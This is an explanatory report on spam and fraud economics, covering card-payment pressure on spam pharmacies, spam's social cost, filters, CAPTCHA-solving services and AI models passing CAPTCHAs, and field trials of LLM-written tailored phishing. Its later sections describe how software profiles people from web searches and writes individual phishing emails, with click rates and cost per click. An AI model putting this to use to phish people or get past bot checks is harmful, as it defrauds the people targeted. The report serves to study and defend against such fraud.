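|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Pharmacies, complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

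After a complaint, pharmacies usually moved to another bank and kept selling. Switching was still expensive, because banks commonly held back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for up to six months, and a seller who lost an account could forfeit more than $1 million.

Sellers of pirated software fared much worse. The table understates their collapse because it counts only 16 accounts with complaints. In January 2012 a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for pirated software, and a week later reported that every such program had closed. A major software maker had complained about all the programs selling its products and then about each new account they opened. Two programs survived by dropping that company's products, which left it with no grounds to complain.

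The remaining pharmacies tried to keep out undercover buyers by telephoning new customers or asking for a scan of a driving licence. One spammer said only about 10% of his orders went through after his program began asking for photo identification. Pharmacies also disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries, and by mid-2012 about 70% of their card payments carried the wrong category code, up from roughly 10% in 2010. Software sellers who tried PayPal and Bitcoin had little success.

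In a 2015 post, Google credited its academic partners with disrupting payments to illegal pharmacies and counterfeit software shops. The company had studied the supply chain behind fake Google accounts in the same way, and made those accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market.

The shops were vulnerable because their customers wanted to pay by card and the card networks could punish the banks. Fraudsters who persuade a victim to send cryptocurrency or make a bank transfer do not need a merchant account, and different rules apply to those payments.

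### A hundred dollars of harm per dollar earned

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. The cost to others was therefore about 100 times the revenue, a figure called the externality ratio.

In Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?*, the economist Joshua Gans, who discussed the paper at a conference, set out the two costs that make up the $20 billion. The larger, $14 billion, is the time people spend on spam that gets past the filters. At five seconds per message and $25 an hour, each message costs about 3.5 cents. The smaller, $6.5 billion, is for anti-spam technology, and is a rough guess close to the annual revenue of the security company Symantec.

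Gans doubted the five-second estimate. The people he asked needed about one second, which would cut the cost of users' time to $2.8 billion. He also put spammers' revenue at about $300 million instead of the published $200 million. The ratio changes a good deal with these inputs.

| Time per message | Revenue of $200 million | Revenue of $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 103 | 68 |
| 1 second | 47 | 31 |

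Other choices make the ratio of harm to revenue too low. Rao and Reiley divided American costs by worldwide revenue, so including other countries' costs would raise the ratio. They also counted everything buyers paid as revenue, although much of it went to pills, postage and bank fees. The revenue figure looks reasonable. According to *PharmaLeaks*, two sister programs, GlavMed and SpamIt, took in $67.7 million in 2009, although some of that came through search engines. Harm of several tens of dollars per dollar earned is therefore a safer claim than exactly 100. In a working-paper version, Reiley and Rao (2012) estimated that spam's ratio was three times that of car theft and at least 100 times that of pollution from cars.

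The cost was high because spam reached everyone and hardly anyone bought anything. Spammers sent about 100 billion messages a day, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a summary by an editor of the journal that published the paper. At that volume, $200 million a year comes to about $5.50 per million messages. This is close to the figure for Storm, although Rao and Reiley drew on research by the group that produced that figure. Mail servers needed more than five times the capacity they would have needed without spam, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Hern's *The economics of spam* (2012).

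Rao and Reiley also estimated that without anti-spam technology people would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion. They did not take this literally, since few people would use email under those conditions. Gans suggested viewing $8 billion to $20 billion a year as the price of an email system in which strangers can write to anyone. He wondered whether that was worth paying, or whether people would prefer a closed circle of contacts. He also noted that security firms earn money from the arms race, and that the largest email providers gain customers because their filters are better.

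### How defenders raised the cost of reaching an inbox

The first filters used lists of forbidden words. An administrator might block every message containing "Viagra", and spammers would respond by misspelling it. Such rules also blocked legitimate messages, such as those from doctors.

Filters that learn from examples became popular from about 2002. These filters compare how often each word appears in known spam and in wanted mail. If a word appears in 5% of spam and 0.1% of wanted mail, finding it in a message multiplies the odds that the message is spam by 50. The filters combine the evidence from many words, so an innocent word can offset a suspicious one, and they keep learning as spam changes. Spammers responded with software that made every copy of a message different, and some put their sales pitch in a picture. An LLM that rewords each message is a more capable version of that software.

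Other defences filter mail by its sender rather than its text. Mail providers share blacklists of internet addresses that have sent spam, and refuse mail from those addresses. According to Kanich and colleagues, spammers turned to large botnets because they needed a supply of addresses with a clean record. Even so, 81% of the Storm computers that reported on their deliveries appeared on one such blacklist at some point. Most of these were already on it when they received their instructions, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half.

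Email authentication helps stop senders from forging a trusted company's address, which a blacklist cannot do. A domain owner, such as a bank, publishes a list of servers that may send its mail (a standard called SPF) and adds a cryptographic signature to each message (DKIM). A third standard, DMARC, lets the owner ask receivers to reject messages that fail these checks. Authentication confirms which domain sent a message, but a spammer who registers a new domain can authenticate its mail too.

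All these methods work better at a large scale. A provider with hundreds of millions of users sees a new campaign arrive in many inboxes at once and can act on the first complaints. Reiley and Rao argue that these economies of scale helped to concentrate email in a few large companies. Kanich and colleagues arranged for Storm to send its pharmacy spam to test accounts. Hotmail let none of it into the inbox and Gmail let in about one message in 15,000, while a commercial filter at the researchers' university department let through one in 760. They cautioned against ranking the services on the basis of one campaign, and their department's filter was set to be slightly more permissive than the default.

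### Why senders never paid postage

A more direct remedy would be to make senders spend computing time or money on each message. In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer should solve a small puzzle for every email, and others proposed a small fee. The idea looks attractive given Storm's revenue. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per message is $10 per million, more than the $7.86 per million that the campaign earned.

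Puzzles would do little to stop spammers, who mostly use other people's computers. If each message required ten seconds of work, an infected computer running all day could send 8,640 messages. Levchenko and colleagues reported that criminals could buy access to infected computers in Asia for $5 to $10 per thousand, or at most one cent each. If each computer lasted a single day, the puzzle would add about $1.16 to the cost of a million messages, which Storm's pharmacy spam would still have earned enough to cover. A charity writing to a million subscribers would need 116 days of computer time for every mailing.

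A ten-second puzzle would at least limit volume, since sending 100 billion messages a day would keep nearly 12 million computers busy. The blacklist that Kanich and colleagues monitored in 2008 contained four to six million addresses at a time, so the puzzle might have halved the amount of spam. But spammers could have concentrated on the most promising recipients or on more profitable offers. Rao and Reiley warned that many anti-spam proposals don't account for this ability to adapt.

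A botnet could supply money less easily than computing time, but a spammer could charge the postage to the owners of infected computers or hijacked accounts. Someone would also have to run a payment system that handled billions of tiny transactions and settled disputes. A provider that required postage, whether in money or computing time, would reject genuine messages to its users until nearly every sender in the world had joined, whereas a filter helps the first provider that installs it.

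### Spam after the 2024 sender rules

The security company Kaspersky estimated that spam made up a little under half of the world's email in 2024, and criminals now use AI to write some of it. Large providers block most spam. Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, nearly 15 billion messages a day, according to figures cited by the email marketing company Emma. A rate of exactly 99.9% would still let through about 15 million unwanted messages a day.

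The concentration of email let a few companies set conditions for sending, which the postage schemes could not do. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced rules for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to their users, as FXRM's *Google and Yahoo's 2024 bulk sender rules, two years on* recounts. From February 2024, these senders had to authenticate their mail, make it easy to unsubscribe and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. The complaint limit discourages spam somewhat as postage would, but it burdens only unpopular senders. A shop whose customers want its newsletter can meet the limit easily, while a spammer who provokes three complaints per thousand messages risks losing access to the inbox.

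Google had already begun to require some form of authentication in 2022, and its *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75%. Under the 2024 rules, Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year, a fall of 65%, according to Google figures in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* by Valimail, which sells authentication services.

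These figures do not measure a fall in spam. Some of the change came from legitimate companies setting up their systems properly, and some spammers will have learned to authenticate their mail. The 265 billion messages equal only about 18 days of what Gmail blocks. The clearest benefit is that mail forging a well-known domain has become easier to reject.

The bulk rules matter least for tailored messages, which LLMs have made much cheaper to produce. A fraudster who sends 200 tailored emails a day from a newly registered domain stays far below the 5,000-message threshold.

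## The record of CAPTCHAs

Spam sent from a webmail account is more likely to arrive than spam sent from an infected computer, so spammers want many webmail accounts. Webmail providers try to stop software from opening accounts by asking each new user to pass a CAPTCHA. The name, coined in 2000, stands for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart. A computer must be able to generate and grade the test but not solve it, while people must find it easy. Early CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters for the user to type.

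CITP's *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game*, a post on a Princeton University blog, describes CAPTCHAs as a way to make access take more effort. Honest users will spend a few seconds solving one to open an account, but spammers who need thousands of accounts supposedly won't do so for each.

### A thousand answers for a dollar

Spammers got around CAPTCHAs by paying people to solve them. When their software meets a CAPTCHA, it sends the image to a solving service, a worker in a low-wage country types the answer, and the software enters it on the website. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied this trade as customers and as workers. From September 2009 to February 2010, they sent a puzzle every five minutes to eight services at once, using CAPTCHAs from 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA, a service that many sites share and Google now runs. They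 treated the most common answer as correct. When they solved about 1,000 puzzles themselves, their answers differed from the most common one about 8% of the time.

| Price per 1,000 answers | Correct answers (median) | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 88% | 9.6 seconds |
| $1 | 87% | 12.8 seconds |
| $2 | 90% | 17.1 seconds |
| $5 | 87% | 15.9 seconds |
| $6 | 90% | 17.3 seconds |
| $6.50 | 80% | 14.1 seconds |
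| $6.60 | 88% | 21.3 seconds |
| $20 | 89% | 9.4 seconds |

More expensive services were hardly more accurate. The faster of the two $1 services rejected many requests at the minimum price, so the researchers had to bid $2. Some services could charge more because they came built into spamming software. The largest service tested answered at least 27 puzzles a second, which implies at least 400 workers, and the industry could solve about a million a day.

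To study the workers, the researchers signed up at two job sites that supplied solving services. They sent each puzzle they received back to the same service as paying customers, so its own workers still solved it. Pay fell from as much as $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to between 50 cents and $1 in 2010, as recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to China, India, Bangladesh and Vietnam. When the researchers used puzzles to ask workers for the current time, 78% of the usable answers matched China's time zone. Krebs on Security (2012) calculated that someone solving six puzzles a minute for eight hours would earn at most $2.88 a day.

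### Why software lost to cheap labour

Attackers could also use software, which costs almost nothing per answer once written. But CAPTCHAs give the attacker the harder job, because the website makes a new puzzle and the attacker has to recognise what is in it. In most security contests, the attacker instead produces something new, such as a reworded spam email, and the defender has to recognise it.

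Motoyama and colleagues tested a program written to read reCAPTCHA's distorted words. It solved 30% of the puzzles from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009, while people solved 75% to 90%. reCAPTCHA then changed its images again, and nobody updated the program. Low accuracy also made such programs easier to detect, since many forums blocked an internet address after five to seven wrong answers.

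The researchers estimated how long such a program would have to last. Suppose it costs $10,000 to write and people charge 50 cents per thousand answers. The program pays for itself only after

$10,000 / $0.0005 = 20 million correct answers

At 30% accuracy, that takes about 67 million attempts, and a website can change its puzzle long before then. The owner of one solving service told the researchers that he had tried solving CAPTCHAs with software and found it "a big waste of time".

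Workers adapted to new puzzles more easily. In December 2009 Microsoft began asking visitors to one of its sites to pick out cats from photographs of cats and dogs. Within about five weeks a solving service offered answers to this puzzle for $4 per thousand, double its usual price. Its workers got 46.5% of the answers right.

### The price of an answer and the value of an account

Since anyone could buy answers, Motoyama and colleagues argued that a CAPTCHA should be judged by comparing the price of an answer with the value of what the test protects. Suppose an answer costs *c*, a new webmail account can send *n* spam messages before the provider closes it, and each message earns *v*. The account is worth opening only if

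*n* × *v* > *c*

At $1 per thousand, solving one CAPTCHA costs $0.001 (*c*). The Storm pharmacy campaign earned roughly $0.00001 per message, so an account had to send about 100 messages to pay for its CAPTCHA. If a provider closed accounts before then, the spam would be unprofitable. The researchers called the estimate rough because it relied on one campaign, and spam from webmail accounts probably earns more per message because more of it arrives.

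A CAPTCHA is most useful alongside other defences. Google, for example, asked for confirmation by text message only after a user had passed a CAPTCHA and done something suspicious, such as opening several accounts from one address. Gmail accounts, which had sold for $8 per thousand on the underground market, became hard to find at any price. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, explained in a comment on Krebs on Security that a CAPTCHA filters out criminals with inefficient businesses, so a website can save its more expensive checks for the rest.

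The test costs honest users far more than it costs attackers. At $1 per thousand, an attacker pays 0.1 cents for an answer. A user who spends 10 seconds on the puzzle, with time valued at $15 an hour, pays

10 / 3,600 × $15 ≈ 4.2 cents

That is about 40 times as much. Website operators bear little of this cost. *reCAPTCHA v2 vs v3 vs Enterprise* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives Google's price as $8 a month for up to 100,000 checks. If every check showed a 10-second puzzle, users would lose about 280 hours, worth roughly $4,200. The test can still be worth having if it prevents more than about 4 cents of abuse for each honest user who takes it.

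Making the puzzle harder does not help once spammers hire people to solve it, because they and honest users then face the same extra work. Rick Wash, who had analysed CAPTCHAs with the economist Jeffrey MacKie-Mason, commented under the CITP post that a harder test can screen out spammers only if it burdens them more than honest users. In the example above, a 20-second puzzle would cost the user another 4 cents and the attacker about another 0.1 cents.

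### Machines catch up

Researchers eventually built neural networks that read distorted text with more than 94% accuracy. By then, many websites had switched to picture puzzles, such as choosing every square that contains a motorcycle. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) compared a program with a person on Google's version, under the same conditions. The program needed slightly fewer challenges to pass, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is not exact, because Google mostly gave the two different kinds of puzzle. The best earlier programs had solved only 68% to 71% of these puzzles.

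These programs were trained for a particular kind of puzzle, whereas multimodal models, which process images as well as text, can try any kind. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) reported that AI agents built on these models performed far below human level on 20 types of CAPTCHA. A year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types in a simulated web page. Four models transcribed distorted text perfectly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average, 90%, but scored 62% on harder versions of five types. When the test also checked whether a model's clicks and drags were consistent with a genuine attempt, Opus 4.6's average on eight types fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model scored 45%.

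Reports about newer models conflict. In September 2026 an Anthropic security report described a CAPTCHA that had stumped one of its models (Capelouto, 2026, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*). According to an account quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026), the model went over the same shapes repeatedly until the puzzle expired. Schneier also mentions unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all 48 levels of a game of CAPTCHA-like puzzles. The failures matter little to criminals, who can still pay a person a fraction of a cent to solve a CAPTCHA.

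Until recently, people were also cheaper than AI models. *COGNITION* (2025) found that multimodal models solved many picture-recognition puzzles for under 10 cents per success, but that six harder types cost 10 to 100 times as much. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that an earlier system using OpenAI's GPT-4o cost 2.4 cents per puzzle. Free models that run on the attacker's own computer have since removed the charge for each answer. *Robot Visions* (2026) reports that one such system passed 92.6% of live reCAPTCHA sessions, averaging 81 seconds each. The paper estimates that each challenge uses 10 to 15 joules, so the electricity for a thousand challenges costs well under a cent.

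Changing its puzzle also protects a website less than it used to. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, whose summary Schneier (2026) reprints in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, describes a system that combines a fast image detector with a slower general model. Altering the images could reduce the detector's accuracy to zero, but it did not fool the general model, whose answers were then used to retrain the detector. In a simulated year of monthly alterations, the system recovered every time, without anyone having to pay $10,000 for another solver. The simulation changed the images but not the type of puzzle, so a website might still gain time by inventing a new type.

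### From puzzles to background checks

CAPTCHA-solving services remain cheap. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) reports stable prices of $1 to $4 per thousand at services that employ people. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) reports prices from 10 cents to $5 at seven services, some of which appear to be automated. At 10 cents per thousand, a spammer earning Storm's revenue per message would need to send only about 10 messages to cover the CAPTCHA for one account. *Broken Gates* also cites an analysis of 22 groups that try stolen passwords in bulk, in which 65% of attacks used solving services and borrowed home internet connections.

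Ousat and colleagues bought 100 answers from each service for every CAPTCHA it supported and asked the company behind the CAPTCHA whether each answer was valid.

| Test | What it relies on | Services offering answers | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2 | Background check, with a picture puzzle if in doubt | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, easy | Picture puzzle | 2 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, hard | Harder picture puzzle | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% |
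| Cloudflare Turnstile | Background check of the browser | 6 of 7 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | Score for the whole visit | 7 of 7 | 0% to 63%, average 23% |

reCAPTCHA v3 shows no puzzle. It scores each visit from 0 to 1 using signs such as the visitor's behaviour and browser, and by default a website accepts scores above 0.5. An answer produced on a stranger's computer carries little of the history that the score depends on. Among 350,174 popular home pages, Ousat and colleagues found 35,786 that used at least one of these tests, and 67% of those used v3.

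The reCAPTCHA v3 score mainly measures how established a user appears to be. Ousat and colleagues found that v3 rejected AI agents in a fresh browser but accepted them when the browser and account had a history of normal use. Once an agent had that history, the test added no measurable cost to further attempts. The attacker then has to get trusted accounts and keep them open.

Google has responded by checking devices. In April 2026 it made reCAPTCHA part of a larger product that runs silent checks on most visitors and can ask a suspicious one to scan a QR code with a phone. In *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, Zhen (2026) says the scan is meant to make automated fraud "economically unviable", the test Motoyama and colleagues proposed. Zhen does not say how much it would cost to defeat the scan. According to heise's *Instead of picture puzzles*, the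 product can also recognise AI agents that prove their identity cryptographically, so a website can admit a customer's shopping assistant and still block other bots.

These checks exclude some honest people. reCAPTCHA now requires recent Google software on Android phones, which is a problem for people whose version of Android lacks it (McNeal, 2026, *Google wants you to prove you're human*). Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, objects that companies will be able to block people who chose those versions to protect their privacy. Google is also testing a check that asks users to make hand gestures at a webcam, but testers beat it with a stock photo (James, 2026, *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan*).

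Other companies make the visitor's computer do a small calculation, as Friendly Captcha's *Google Cloud Fraud Defense* describes. This spares users the puzzle and the device check, but like the calculations once proposed for email, it costs little to an attacker who can run it on other people's computers.

### Where the comparison with fraud holds

Solving services defeated CAPTCHAs by using real people to complete them. Any defence against fraud that tests whether a message looks human has the same weakness. Even with a perfect detector of AI-written text, the workers who run romance scams would pass, and an honest customer who used an LLM to write to a bank might fail. Background scores and device checks are more useful because they assess whether the visitor has something to lose if the account is closed.

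The comparison with CAPTCHAs understates the difficulty of stopping fraud in one respect. A website writes its own CAPTCHAs and can replace them overnight, but a bank cannot change what its customers' normal messages and payments look like. Fraudsters write the new scam messages, and defenders have to recognise them.

Paying 0.1 cents to solve a CAPTCHA matters to a spammer who earns a thousandth of a cent per message. But a fraudster who takes $2,000 from each victim could open 1,000 accounts to find one victim and pay only $1 for the CAPTCHAs. However, passing a CAPTCHA is only the first step of a fraud.

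The price of a CAPTCHA answer has barely changed since 2010, even though machines can now solve many of the puzzles. This is a poor guide to how AI will affect scams that depend on long conversations. People already solved CAPTCHAs for 0.1 cents each, so a machine could save an attacker at most that much per puzzle, whereas conversation is the main cost of a romance scam.

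## Field experiments with AI-written phishing

Researchers test how well phishing emails work by sending harmless ones to real people and counting how many click the link, which opens a page that explains the test. Since 2023, several teams have used such trials to compare AI-written emails with human-written ones. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of emails tailored to individuals.

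### Four kinds of email at one university

The trial was part of the regular phishing training for staff at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. It covered 7,741 employees, including researchers, office staff and working students, and compared four kinds of email.

For the tailored AI emails, software searched the web for each employee's email address, condensed the results into a short profile and wrote an email based on it, often an invitation to a conference or a joint project. The researchers wrote none of these emails, but they read each one before it went out and removed four as inappropriate. For comparison, a senior security researcher tailored 100 emails by hand, spending five minutes on each person's public information and two minutes on writing.

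Each generic email had the same text for every recipient. For the AI-written one, OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted three emails, and the researchers picked an invitation to a survey about communication at the university. The human-written one asked readers to reset a password, and the researchers adapted it from the university's earlier training exercises.

| Kind of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
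|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored, AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Tailored, human | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, human | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The 10.0% rate for tailored AI emails is a share of emails sent, while the other three rates are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, the rate for tailored AI emails was 10.4%.

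The two generic emails did about equally well, so using an LLM to write a mass email didn't help here. Tailoring made the difference, and the security researcher did it much better than the software. With only 99 delivered emails, that one researcher's true rate could be from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the software's rate.

### Double or triple the click rate

Czybik and colleagues write that tailoring by LLM almost triples the click rate. This overstates the effect, because the tailored and generic emails mostly went to different people. The software could tailor emails only for the 4,010 employees whose addresses turned up information on the web. Most of the generic emails went to the other 3,731, who clicked less. More of the emails to that group also bounced, which suggests that some accounts were no longer in use.

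The trial also included a fairer comparison, in which the researchers sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen employees who did have information on the web. Of the 547 emails that arrived, 32 drew a click (5.9%). Tailored AI emails had a click rate of 10.4%, so tailoring multiplied the rate by about 1.8. The difference is still far too large to be due to chance.

The published ratios also vary because they compare different groups of emails. The paper's figure of 2.74 matches a comparison of all tailored emails, including the 24 clicks on the human-written ones, with all generic emails. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a press summary from the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, gives 2.4, which is the rate for tailored AI emails divided by the rate for the password-reset email.

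Earlier training may have lowered click rates for the generic emails. In two password-reset exercises at the university in 2024, 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff clicked. The 2026 paper's password-reset email closely resembled those exercises, so staff had practised spotting that kind of message, but not personal invitations.

Several features of the trial probably made the tailored emails less effective than a real fraudster's. The researchers used small open models from late 2024 and early 2025 that ran on their own hardware, partly for privacy. In a small side test with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles. The university also told staff about the exercise a week beforehand and asked them to delete anything suspicious. An earlier experiment that Czybik and colleagues cite found that people clicked more without such a warning.

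Other conditions may have helped the emails succeed. The university exempted the sending server from its spam filter. University staff publish a lot about their work and often get invitations from strangers, which gives the software plausible themes. Czybik and colleagues warn against applying their click rates to other organisations.

### Why longer profiles drew fewer clicks

The researchers expected the software to write more convincing emails when it had more information about the recipient. To test this, they divided the employees into three roughly equal groups by profile length.

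| Length of profile | Click rate, tailored AI emails | Click rate, generic emails |
|---|---|---|
| Short (up to about 350 words) | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Long (over about 500 words) | 6.3% | 5.5% |

People with long profiles clicked half as often as the rest. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the software made poorer use of long profiles. It repeated the facts when it had only a few, but paraphrased and strayed from the subject when it had more. They measured this by counting shared words and found that 70% of the emails in the long-profile group had almost no frequent words in common with the profile, compared with 62% to 65% in the other two groups. That difference seems too small to halve the click rate by itself.

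People with a large public presence may be harder to fool, but the generic emails offer little support for this, since people with long profiles clicked on them as often as people with short ones. However, each figure in the right-hand column is based on only about 180 emails, so a real difference could have gone undetected. Alternatively, prominent academics may receive so many genuine invitations from strangers that they ignore most of them, whoever writes them. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations.

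In Braunschweig, the software had the most success with people about whom it had found only a few paragraphs, and it gained very little with those about whom it had found the most. This complicates the idea that AI will expose everyone with a large digital footprint. The idea draws support from Herley's argument that targeted attackers need a cheap way to find unusually valuable victims, since a public profile looks like a good guide to a person's value.

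### One email flagged out of 3,949

Czybik and colleagues also tested whether the university's defences would have caught the tailored emails without the exemption. The commercial spam filter and a second security system flagged one of the 3,949 emails. An invitation with a link looks like ordinary academic mail, so the text contained little that the filter could identify as phishing.

Heiding and colleagues, whose trial of AI-written spear phishing appears below, did not ask anyone to exempt their emails from filtering. They report that commercial filters blocked none of the AI-written emails but did block several that they had copied from a public phishing archive during preparation. The probability of delivery, *d* in the profit formula, was close to 1 for well-written, individual emails in both studies.

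Both results describe small campaigns that the filters had never seen. Czybik and colleagues note that their software used the same few invented senders for thousands of emails, so a defender who knew about the campaign could have identified it by their names. A large email provider that saw the same names at many organisations would probably notice this sooner than one university could. How much that helps depends on how quickly the provider acts, because the average phishing campaign lasts 21 hours, according to earlier research cited in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024).

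### What a click costs

The software took about 50 hours on one graphics processor to process 4,010 addresses. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $100, and web searches cost another $20, so each email cost just under three cents. The security researcher took seven minutes per email, which costs $3.50 at $30 an hour for skilled work.

Let *w* be the cost of writing an email, *b* the cost of reaching one address and *r* the click rate. Then

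cost per click = (*w* + *b*) / *r*

If reaching an address costs nothing, a click on a tailored AI email costs $0.03 / 0.10 = $0.30, and a click on a human-tailored one costs $3.50 / 0.242, or about $14. The AI emails drew clicks at less than half the rate of the human-tailored ones, but each click cost about a fiftieth as much.

Generic emails cost almost nothing to write. With a click rate of 4%, a click on a generic email costs *b* / 0.04. Tailoring by AI is cheaper per click only if

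(0.03 + *b*) / 0.10 < *b* / 0.04

which is true when *b* is more than two cents.

| Cost of reaching one address | Generic | Tailored, AI | Tailored, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 cents (bulk spam in 2008) | 0.2 cents | 30 cents | $14.46 |
| 1 cent | 25 cents | 40 cents | $14.50 |
| 2 cents | 50 cents | 50 cents | $14.55 |
| 10 cents | $2.50 | $1.30 | $14.88 |

With the fairer click rates of 5.9% and 10.4%, the threshold rises to nearly four cents per address. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of reaching an address at about one cent, mainly because senders have to keep replacing web domains that filters block. At that price, generic phishing still produces cheaper clicks. This may be one reason mass phishing survives even though anyone can now have an email tailored for three cents.

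A stronger model would lower the threshold. If the software matched the security researcher's 24.2% click rate at the same three cents, tailoring would be cheaper per click once reaching an address cost more than 0.6 cents, which is still about 75 times the price of bulk spam delivery in 2008.

The average cost per click matters most to a fraudster who can always find more addresses. A fraudster targeting one company's staff has a fixed list, and cares about the cost of each additional click. For every 100 people on the list, a generic email would get four clicks. Tailoring the emails with AI adds about six more for $3, or 50 cents per extra click. Having a skilled person write them instead of AI adds another 14 clicks but costs $347 more, or about $24 per extra click.

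Whether that is worth paying depends on the value of a click. Heiding and colleagues assume, based on an industry estimate, that a successful phishing attack brings in $136. They found no credible figure for the share of clicks that lead to a payoff, so they used three conversion rates from legitimate online marketing.

| Assumed share of clicks that pay | Value of a click | AI tailoring at 50 cents per extra click | Human tailoring at $24 per extra click |
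|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (property) | $0.82 | Pays | Does not pay |
| 2.35% (median industry) | $3.20 | Pays | Does not pay |
| 7.9% (food and drink) | $10.74 | Pays | Does not pay |

For a fixed list, AI tailoring would therefore be worthwhile at all three rates, and human tailoring at none. The result for human tailoring depends on the wage. Heiding and colleagues also consider a fraudster earning the global average, which they put at $2.25 an hour. At that wage, seven minutes of work costs 26 cents and an extra click from human tailoring costs about $1.64, so human tailoring would be worthwhile at the two higher rates. Cheap labour could compete with software here, as it did with CAPTCHAs, but few people who write as well as a senior security researcher work for $2.25 an hour.

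Heiding and colleagues estimate that building their system also took 260 hours of work, worth about $16,000. For a fraudster with low wages, the system would pay for itself after about 2,800 targets at the highest conversion rate, 9,900 at the middle one and 46,000 at the lowest. A university the size of Braunschweig would have enough targets only at the highest rate. The estimates leave out the work that follows a click (*h* in the profit formula), and Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes phishing look more profitable than it is.

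### The same kind of email, 10% or 54%

Heiding and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of attack as the Braunschweig trial, using software that researched each target and wrote an individual email. Their click rates were about five times as high as those in the Braunschweig trial.

Researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and university mailing lists, randomly divided them into four groups of about 25, and sent each group a different kind of email. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary scam email, 54% for both an email by human phishing experts and emails written entirely by AI, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct before sending. The AI emails came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in 2024.

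These volunteers were easier targets than the Braunschweig staff. They had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails" in return for a $5 gift card, so they were expecting messages from strangers, and nobody had warned them about phishing. They had also told the researchers their university and field of study, which helped the software find the right person. Many were students, and an offer of research work appealed to them.

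The finding that AI matched the experts is also uncertain. With about 25 people in a group, a measured click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 71%. The experts also wrote one message about a research project to suit everyone in the group, rather than tailoring their email to individuals. In 11 of the 24 copies, the link mistakenly extended over the last 25 words of the message, and eight of those 11 recipients clicked. Five of the 13 people who received the email as intended clicked (38%). Heiding and colleagues point out that the numbers are too small to show whether the mistake increased clicks.

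When the experts worked on individual targets, they spent about 34 minutes on each, almost five times as long as the researcher in Braunschweig. The two trials reached different conclusions about whether AI equals a skilled person, partly because "a skilled person" meant something different in each.

### How much the pretext matters

Bethany and colleagues gave the same three briefs to a communications professional and to OpenAI's GPT-4, a 2023 model, so that only the writer varied. They sent the resulting emails to 9,129 employees of a large US public university, including student workers. The emails bypassed the university's spam filter and appeared to be internal, as if a fraudster had taken over a colleague's account.

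| Pretext | Click rate, human | Click rate, GPT-4 | Share of clickers who then entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisor wants details of professional development | 21.7% | 21.3% | 50% |
| Book glasses for the coming solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% | 39% |
| An unknown colleague offers remote work | 4.5% | 4.8% | 23% |
| All emails | 10.9% | 12.2% | 44% |

GPT-4 did clearly better with only one of the three pretexts, eclipse glasses. Across all the emails, its advantage was 1.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant under the usual two-sided test. The pretext mattered far more, since people were more than four times as likely to click on a request from their supervisor as on a job offer.

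The design probably understates the difference between human and GPT-4 writers, because the researchers edited the human emails to match the GPT-4 ones in sender, subject, degree of personalisation and urgency. It still shows that a fraudster gains more from a plausible relationship than from better writing. Of the 463 people who entered data, 34 answered a follow-up questionnaire, and they gave the internal address as the main reason for their trust. An LLM cannot provide that address, so a fraudster has to hijack an account to get it.

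Generic phishing emails from before LLMs can draw a higher click rate than the tailored AI emails did in Braunschweig. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) covers 192,840 simulated phishing emails sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020, and 12.5% of the emails drew a click. A click rate therefore means little without a comparison group from the same place. The mix of people in a sample can also shift its click rate considerably, since employees who clicked in one campaign had a 20% chance of clicking in the next, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked.

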